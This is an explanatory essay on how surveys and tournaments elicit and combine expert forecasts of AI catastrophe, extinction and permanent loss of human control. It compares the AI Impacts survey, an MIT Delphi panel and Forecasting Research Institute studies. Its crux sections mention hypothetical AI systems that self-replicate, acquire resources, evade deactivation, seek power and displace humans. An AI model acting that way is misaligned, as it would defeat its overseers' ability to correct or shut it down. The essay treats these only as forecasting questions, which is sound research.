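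The group asked to give years for set probabilities predicted a 50% chance by 2040 that machines would outperform people at every task, while the group asked to give probabilities for set years reached 50% in 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found later predictions when respondents were given the years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

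The name of the milestone mattered even more. The 50% date was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The preprint suggests that some respondents may have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

The extinction questions always asked for a probability, so we don't know how much the format would change those answers. Individual forecasters can check for themselves by answering both ways. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance of permanent loss of control by the end of 2040, and then says the chance will reach 10% in 2043. Together, these answers put four times as much risk in the three years after 2040 as in all the years before it. The forecaster may have a reason for this, but otherwise one of the numbers should change. (For very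 small probabilities, it can matter even more whether people answer in percentages or odds.)

### Combining five answers

The 1,321 answers to the basic extinction question have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and newspapers could fairly report either. A smaller example shows why they differ. Five people give 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70% as the probability of permanent loss of control by the end of 2040. The table combines their answers using the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds, then repeats this with the 0% replaced by a small positive number.

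| Rule | Lowest answer 0% | Lowest answer 0.1% | Lowest answer one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

The median is the middle person's answer, however far away the others are. If the 70% became 99%, the median would stay at 5%. That is useful if extreme answers are likely to be mistakes or protests, but it loses information if the person at 70% knows something the others do not.

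The mean, the usual choice for bets, treats the five people as equally likely to be right. High answers dominate it, with the person who answered 70% contributing 14 of the 19.2 percentage points.

The geometric mean of odds treats each answer as a noisy reading of the same evidence, with errors that multiply the odds up or down. Moving from 0.1% to one in a million is then a huge change, even though the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the average 0%, whatever the other answers are. Many survey respondents who type 0 presumably mean "too small to bother with", so an analyst has to choose a number to replace it, and that choice can determine the result. Samotsvety's practice of dropping the highest and lowest answers avoids the problem and gives 4.9% here.

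The mean and the median also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose something happens that is three times as likely if loss of control is coming than if it isn't, and all five people update correctly. Their answers become 0%, 2.9%, 13.6%, 42.9% and 87.5%, with a mean of 29.4%. But a reader who had adopted the old mean of 19.2% as their own forecast should now be at 41.6%. The reader's figure is higher because the evidence is also a reason to give more weight to the people who had expected it, while a new survey would still count all five equally. The median goes from 5% to 13.6% whether the five people are surveyed again or the reader updates the old median. So the change in a repeated survey's mean isn't a reliable guide to how far a reader's own forecast should move.

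### The MIT panel

The researcher survey covered nearly the right event but gave no useful date. The date in a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is close to 2030, though the event is much broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk or governance to qualify, and they rated only the areas they said they knew.

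Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave ratings and could explain them in writing. In October, they saw charts of the group's ratings and the reasons behind them, and could revise their own. They repeated this in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons can show when two people have read a definition differently.

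For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030. They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* defines each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
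|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule |

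An outcome that involved several kinds of harm was classified by the most severe one. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest average, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. The average for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones was about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic measures.

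### A catastrophe people can recover from

These numbers are far above most forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030, largely because the threshold is much lower. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the number the usual definition requires, which is 10% of humanity, and the MIT scale doesn't require any deaths. One panellist wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep losses from discrimination by biased AI models below $20 billion a year. Over five years that would add up to $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe if losses are counted cumulatively, even though people could still switch off every AI system involved.

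A permanent loss of control would almost certainly count as catastrophic on this scale, since it threatens humanity's existence or its rights everywhere. The 17% for AI with conflicting goals is therefore a rough upper bound on the panel's probability of permanent loss of control by that route before September 2030. The bound is very loose because the 17% also includes expensive accidents that people survive and repair, and the study gives no way to separate the two. The panel's separate category for loss of human agency doesn't isolate permanent loss of control either, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines it to include people handing key decisions to AI and becoming less able to shape their own lives, which need not be permanent.

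The 18 results can't be added together either. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were all independent and 10% if they were 18 descriptions of the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

The individual figures may also be too high. Every published figure is a mean, so if nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the figure is 10.8%. People also rated their own specialities, where concern may run highest. The answer format may also have raised the figures. An expert with no idea what to expect could spread the points evenly and put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest average in the study. Even with pragmatic measures, the average probability of catastrophe was 5% or more for all 24 risks, including toxic content and AI that works less well for some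 groups of people. Experts seem to have been reluctant to put almost no points on catastrophe, whatever the risk.

### Asking for a range

The MIT format lets experts spread their belief across outcomes, but neither study asked how unsure people were about the probabilities themselves. An interviewer trained in expert elicitation can find out with four questions, in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
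2. What is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The best guess comes third because people who give it first tend to set the limits too close to it. Asking for the low and high values separately makes them look for reasons in both directions, and a good interviewer asks what those reasons are. The confidence question comes last because people are often better at judging a range they have already given than at producing a 90% range on demand.

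This works well for a quantity somebody can later measure, such as the number of fish in a lake, but nobody will measure the true probability of permanent loss of control by 2040. The interviewer can make the questions meaningful by asking what probability the expert might give after a year of full-time study.

Experts will state different levels of confidence, so analysts usually stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 4% and a range of 0.5% to 20%, with 60% confidence. Converting the figures to log odds and multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60 gives an 80% range of about 0.25% to 31%. Doing the same with the percentages themselves would put the lower limit at minus 0.7%, which is impossible. Another expert might have the same best guess but give a range of 3% to 5% with 80% confidence. A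 survey that asked only for a best guess would record 4% for both experts.

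## The 2022 tournament: asking for very small probabilities

The AI Impacts survey took respondents about 15 minutes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to spend four months on similar questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty-nine were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other large risks. The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other and that their forecasts would move closer together.

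Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed them with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. Each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, and they argued and revised again.
4. The merged groups saw what other groups had forecast and why, and made their final revisions.

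Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. For questions about later years, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. It also gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

### The forecasts

Rose Hadshar and the institute published the medians for AI. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

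| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but their forecast for 2100 is less than six times as high. For extinction, the ratio falls from 200 for 2030 to about 8 for 2100. In relative terms, the two groups therefore differ most where the probabilities are smallest.

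Nobody forecast 2040, but if the yearly risk is constant between 2030 and 2050, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is about 0.37% for the superforecasters and 2.7% for the experts. The superforecasters' medians imply a yearly risk about thirty times as high in the two decades after 2030 as in the years before, while the experts' medians imply a five- or sixfold rise. The superforecasters may have been confident that no dangerous system could exist by 2030, or they may have used 0.01% for 2030 to mean "practically zero".

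"Expert" is a loose term here. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been the ones who thought such questions deserved months of work, so selection could explain part of the gap between the groups, though nobody knows how much.

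### Surviving without control

Both questions are defined by the number of deaths. Some teams gave low forecasts for extinction because killing nearly everyone would be very difficult. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to put effort into hunting them down. That is a good argument against extinction, but it hardly affects a forecast of permanent loss of control, because people in a remote village could survive because they pose no threat to the AI system and still not be in charge of anything.

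The extinction forecasts give a rough minimum for the probability of permanent loss of control. If AI systems outside human control kill everyone, humans have permanently lost control, so anyone who gives 0.02% to extinction by that route before 2030 should give at least 0.02% to permanent loss of control. The minimum is only rough because the question also covered people using obedient AI to kill everyone. The teams also disagreed about control itself, for example about whether people would let AI run critical systems because it is efficient or refuse because it is risky. But the tournament did not ask anyone for a probability of losing control.

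### Answers close to zero

The superforecasters' medians for 2030 are 0.01% and 0.0001%, both powers of ten. People choosing among numbers this small tend to choose how many zeros to write, and one more zero makes the forecast ten times smaller. Rounding also makes a group look more certain than it is. If many people type exactly 0.01%, the median will probably be 0.01% in any similar sample, and its confidence interval will be narrow even if each person would have been equally happy with 0.001%.

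Rounding can also make two forecasts hard to reconcile. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their median was 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Someone who held both views would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% or less. If that person had meant 0.5% and rounded it up to 1%, the limit would be 45%. Medians come from different people and need not be consistent with each other, but rounding one answer by half a percentage point can imply a very different view of AI progress.

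The response scale can also make small probabilities hard to express. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from cancer specialists by having them mark a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists found the line gave them little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look pleasing. On a ten-centimetre line, the tournament experts' 0.35% would be a third of a millimetre from the zero end. The superforecasters' 0.01% would be a hundredth of a millimetre from it, much less than the width of a pencil mark. Asking the specialists to picture a hundred patients did not work well either, because the cancer was so rare.

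Errors in very small probabilities are mostly upward, since nobody can answer below zero. Suppose 100 people all believe the probability is one in a million, and one of them types 1% by mistake. The mean becomes about 0.01%, a hundred times too high. The median doesn't change, but it would if everyone made the same mistake.

Asking people about a very small probability may itself cause one such mistake. According to Avital Morris, who wrote up the institute's research plans, people usually treat such a probability as zero but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it.

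Superforecasters' proven records are little evidence of whether they can tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% chance. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes between the two. It can even favour a forecaster who rules out a fairly common event. *The problem with the Brier score* gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance, and a forecast of 0% scores better on average than one of 25%.

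### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. The institute then showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It asked them to give their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". Their medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

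The second AI figure is about 600,000 times lower than the first. No plausible news about AI could justify a change that large, so at least one of the formats, and possibly both, must have produced answers that had little to do with what people believed. People asked for a percentage tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, whereas people who have just read about lightning and presidents have seen that the chance of a rare event can be one in millions.

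The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Participants in the discussion of the announcement proposed two more versions to separate the effects, one giving the same rare examples in percentages and one asking for 1 in X after ordinary examples such as dice and shared birthdays.

An institute employee, commenting personally, thought the format probably affected the tournament's forecasters less, because many experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. That is plausible, but the effect could still be large. If asking in odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 would become about 1 in 260,000.

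### Better ways to ask

The 1-in-X format makes small probabilities easier to express, which helps people who already have one in mind. The graduates' answers suggest that for everyone else it may only replace one arbitrary figure with another.

Morris suggests comparisons, a method from research on how people judge brightness or loudness. The interviewer names a known risk and asks whether the unfamiliar one is more or less likely, then repeats the question with other risks until the range is narrow enough. Comparisons also let people check an answer they have already given. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI by 2030 is about a third of the lifetime chance of dying from lightning. A forecaster who gave that answer and finds it much too high or too low by comparison can see that it doesn't match their belief. The first comparison could still pull answers toward it,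 so it would make sense to start half the forecasters with a common event and half with a very rare one, and check whether the two groups give similar answers.

Forecasters can also avoid judging a tiny probability directly by splitting the event into steps, as Carlsmith did. A forecaster might give a 5% chance that AI systems capable of killing a tenth of humanity exist by 2030, a 10% chance that they or their users then try, and a 2% chance that the attempt succeeds in time. The product is 0.01%, but each of the three probabilities is closer to those people judge in ordinary life. This approach shares the problems of Carlsmith's list, such as correlated steps.

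Whether training improves judgements of rare, high-impact events is an open question. Philip Tetlock and colleagues treated it as one in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), their reply to critics led by Nassim Taleb, who had called research on superforecasting a "masquerade". Training normally relies on feedback, which is scarce for such events. Someone who answered one question a day, each about an event with a true probability of 0.01%, would wait about 27 years on average for one of the events to happen.

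The institute's plan for later research avoids this problem by using simulated worlds. The researchers know how often an event happens in a simulation, so they can compare forecasts with the true figure, even if it is one in 100,000. They also planned to check whether good forecasters, given incentives, contradict themselves when they judge very small probabilities. Success in these tests would show that people can handle such numbers, but not that they know enough about AI to choose the right one. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director, describes the position after the tournament: "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Karger thought the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

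Morris reports an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a thousandfold difference, we should assume the higher figure and be more cautious. Averaging the two supports much of this. If they are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.0005%, which is half the higher figure and 500 times the lower. The argument is weaker if people rarely understate such risks and often overstate them, because then the lower figure deserves more weight.

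### Predicting the other forecasters

An accuracy prize cannot work for a question about extinction. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, so the most profitable answer is always 0%. Forecasts for 2050 and 2100 also take decades to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed ways to run forecasting tournaments despite such slow feedback. One substitute for the outcome is other people's judgement.

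In reciprocal scoring, participants give their own forecast and also predict the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. Organisers reward participants for the accuracy of these predictions, which they can score as soon as the tournament ends. The institute calls this "intersubjective accuracy". The idea is that if a group reasons well, predicting its answer takes much of the same work as finding the right answer, since participants have to know the arguments and judge which will persuade careful people. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that, on questions with known outcomes, these scores identify good forecasters almost as well as scores based on the outcomes.

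The participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts tended to estimate lower risks, among both experts and superforecasters. The table shows the median forecasts of the top fifth of each group.

| Event | Top fifth of | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
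| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The top experts' median for extinction by 2100 is less than a tenth of the 3% median for all experts. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be more accurate about the distant future, this is a reason to prefer the lower forecasts. Hadshar and the institute call this link plausible but unproven, since the evidence comes from short-range questions.

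They also suggest that superforecasters may simply know what their friends think, because they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts.

The score could also favour people with low forecasts even if they were no more skilled. People often assume that others think much as they do. If a group's median is 0.4%, someone who believes 0.4% and assumes that others agree will score very well, while someone who believes 10% and assumes the same will score badly, whichever of them is right about AI. This can explain why worried people scored worse, but it doesn't explain the whole result. The top superforecasters gave 0.088% for extinction by 2100, well below the medians they were trying to predict. If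 the best scorers had simply assumed that others agreed with them, their own forecasts would have been close to those medians. But with only 16 people in that group and five in the other, a few individuals could account for the difference.

Outside the tournament, Samotsvety's members also had strong records, and in September 2022 they gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, if no other catastrophe came first. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's near-term questions. Intersubjective accuracy is some reason to lean toward the lower forecasts, but the evidence is too weak to dismiss the higher ones.

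### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite the rewards for good arguments. On the most disputed questions, such as extinction from AI by 2100, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

A superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% could have reached agreement without dramatic evidence. They would meet at about 1.1% if each changed their odds by a factor of about 2.8, and taking the other side's considered opinion seriously might be enough for that. After four months, most of the forecasters had moved less than that.

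Part of the explanation may be practical. In *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes McCluskey's complaint that the discussion covered too many questions. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, but McCluskey would rather have argued about a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants remembered hasty notes, mostly anonymous teammates, and waiting more than a week for replies.

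These complaints suggest that a better-run debate might have changed people's forecasts more. But when the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most still did not want to change their answers. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement may have been about how fragile the world is, which several months of comments on AI would do little to settle.

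Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results, he lowered it to between 20% and 25%. He pointed out that the experts and superforecasters had not updated at all after seeing each other's numbers.

### An hour at Harvard

A much shorter event changed people's views more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

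The audience chose among seven ranges to answer the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date and assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, while the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean describes the change better, because 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

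| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the talk gave them arguments they hadn't heard before. People who already knew the subject mostly kept their estimates, as the tournament's forecasters did. Two of the ten experts lowered theirs, which is too few to suggest that expertise makes people resistant to the arguments or more optimistic.

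Novelty probably explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Alexander suspects that many people in the tournament had barely encountered the case for extinction from AI, and most of them did not change their forecasts either. Tournament participants read written comments from people on both sides and had prizes at stake, whereas the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and answered the same questions again minutes later. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk. Their study also had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

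Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This compares the observed split, in which 29 estimates went up and six went down, with an even split. It is strong evidence that the event raised people's estimates, but it isn't evidence about AI. If anything, the lopsided split is a reason for caution, because people who could have guessed that the talk would worry them should have allowed for that in their earlier estimates.

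Measured in odds, the change in the mean from 50.5% to 56.9% was also fairly small, a factor of about 1.3. The same factor would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction by 2100 to 0.49%. Both figures round to 0%, and both would have fallen under "under 5%" on the Harvard form.

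## Sceptics and worried experts look for evidence that would change their minds

The 2022 tournament had 59 questions, and some participants blamed its failure to change minds on having too much to discuss. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and one subject. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

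The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The institute found the 11 worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through its own search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views.

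The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the remaining gap, since each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics left out the worried participants' first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Lifland and Soares had already made the worried participants' point when objecting to Carlsmith's list of steps.

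### When the event is not extinction

In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A takeover that most people survive would usually not count. One worried participant lowered their forecast for this reason, moving some probability from catastrophe to takeover. The figures of 0.12% and 20% are therefore poor estimates of the probability of permanent loss of control, and are probably too low.

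The institute also asked about wider sets of outcomes. In the table, "bad outcomes" means that AI causes extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
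| Any bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any bad outcome from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any bad outcome from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any bad outcome in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group's forecast is about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, 32 times for the deaths of most people, and less than five times for any bad outcome this century. Over a thousand years the two groups nearly agree. The gap for existential catastrophe is the larger one as a ratio, but in percentage points it is smaller than the gap for the deaths of most people (20 points against 31). The sceptics also expected AI to cause trouble, but later, and they doubted that it would kill everyone.

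The question closest to loss of control was when, if ever, AI will have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This required AI to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". A median of 2045 suggests that the typical worried participant put the chance by the end of 2040 not far below one half, more than twice that group's figure for existential catastrophe by 2100. Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad, and people might hand over power in ways they could reverse. Still, the answers show that a forecast of deaths can leave out much of the chance that humans lose control.

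The 405-year difference arose even though both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics expected a delay partly because some important tasks might resist automation for a long time, as driving has, and robots might lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the worried group's 4%, that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision.

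### How a crux works

The participants' main job was to find cruxes, which are questions that resolve soon and whose answers would change someone's forecast of the distant event. A crux needs three numbers: the probability of a yes, and the forecasts of the distant event after a yes and after a no. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened.

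Alice has no choice about the third number. Her two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average to her present one:

20% = 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × (forecast after a no)

This gives 15.7% if the answer is no. Her forecast has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3, so the expected changes cancel. The institute asked participants for only the first two numbers and calculated the third.

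People easily break this rule, for example by saying that a dangerous incident would raise their forecast but that years without one would leave it unchanged. The rule also limits how often a sceptic can expect their forecast to rise sharply. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to all the evidence that would take them to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already the whole 0.1%. In most futures, such a person's forecast will stay the same or fall slowly even if they are wrong about AI, so a slow decline is weak evidence that they were right.

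To compare cruxes, the institute calculated their value of information, which is how much an answer would improve the forecast on average. One way to write it uses the penalty a forecaster expects under the logarithmic score. For someone who believes a probability x, that penalty is

H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

If p is the present forecast, c the chance of a yes, and q₁ and q₀ the forecasts after a yes and a no, then

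value of information = H(p) − [c × H(q₁) + (1 − c) × H(q₀)]

Alice now expects a penalty of H(20%), or 0.500. A yes would raise it to 0.593, because 28% is a less certain forecast than 20%, and a no would lower it to 0.435. The weighted average is 0.490, so learning the answer lowers her expected penalty by 0.010. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would lower it by the full 0.500. Her crux therefore provides about 2.1% of the reduction an oracle would, and similar percentages below have the same meaning.

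An alarming event can score badly on this measure if it is improbable. The median sceptic would raise their forecast to 1.3%, over ten times its starting value, if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave that only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They are worth watching for, but a forecaster who plans to revise on a schedule will learn more from questions about less dramatic events.

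### What would move each side

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four questions got about an hour each. The table shows the median answers to some of the most informative questions. In the table, "forecast" means the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Forecast if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Forecast if yes / no |
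|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts chosen by the worried side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
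| Median tournament superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters put the chance of extinction-capable technology by 2100 above 90% | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Developers try to disable an AI costing over $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

The medians in one row can come from different people, so they need not obey the averaging rule, although each person's answers should.

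Each group's best crux was whether the people it already trusted would change their minds. For the median worried participant, the alignment researchers' estimates were worth 2.4% as much as an oracle's answer. For the median sceptic they were worth nothing, while other superforecasters' estimates were worth 1.15%. Participants probably assumed that if people who reason well had changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened to justify it, and each side doubted how well the other reasoned. A question like this can widen the disagreement, because the alignment researchers most likely won't change their minds, in which case the worried group's forecast would rise and the sceptics' would stay the same.

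The sceptics' other cruxes were mostly about demonstrations and deadly technology. Many sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to an AI that actually did something dangerous. The worried group cared more about whether anyone was learning to align AI. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast on learning that the US economy had grown by 4% a year, or that the US government required testing before deployment.

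Participants disagreed about what even a much larger economic change would mean. For the worried group, the most informative question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. They put the probability at 43%, and the sceptics put it at 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would not change it. Some would take the growth as a sign that dangerously capable AI had arrived, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

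### An evaluator's finding on autonomous AI

The question most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar evaluation project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Counting both its short and long versions, this was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

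Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair for whom the effect was of median size, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave existential catastrophe 0.20% and the finding 15%, and would go to 0.22% after a yes and 0.196% after a no. Yael gave the catastrophe 22.9% and the finding 31.5%, and would go to 30.5% or 19.4%. A yes would therefore widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. Using 22% as a compromise probability for the finding, Rosenberg and colleagues expect a gap of 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. (They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points.)

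The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is. Yael expects to stay at 22.9% on average, as the rule requires. Blake thinks a yes is less likely, and so expects Yael to end up at about 21.1% on average. If they had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points could not have shrunk. People who want to settle an argument about the distant future should therefore look for near-term questions on which they disagree, even if those questions are not about the events that frighten them most.

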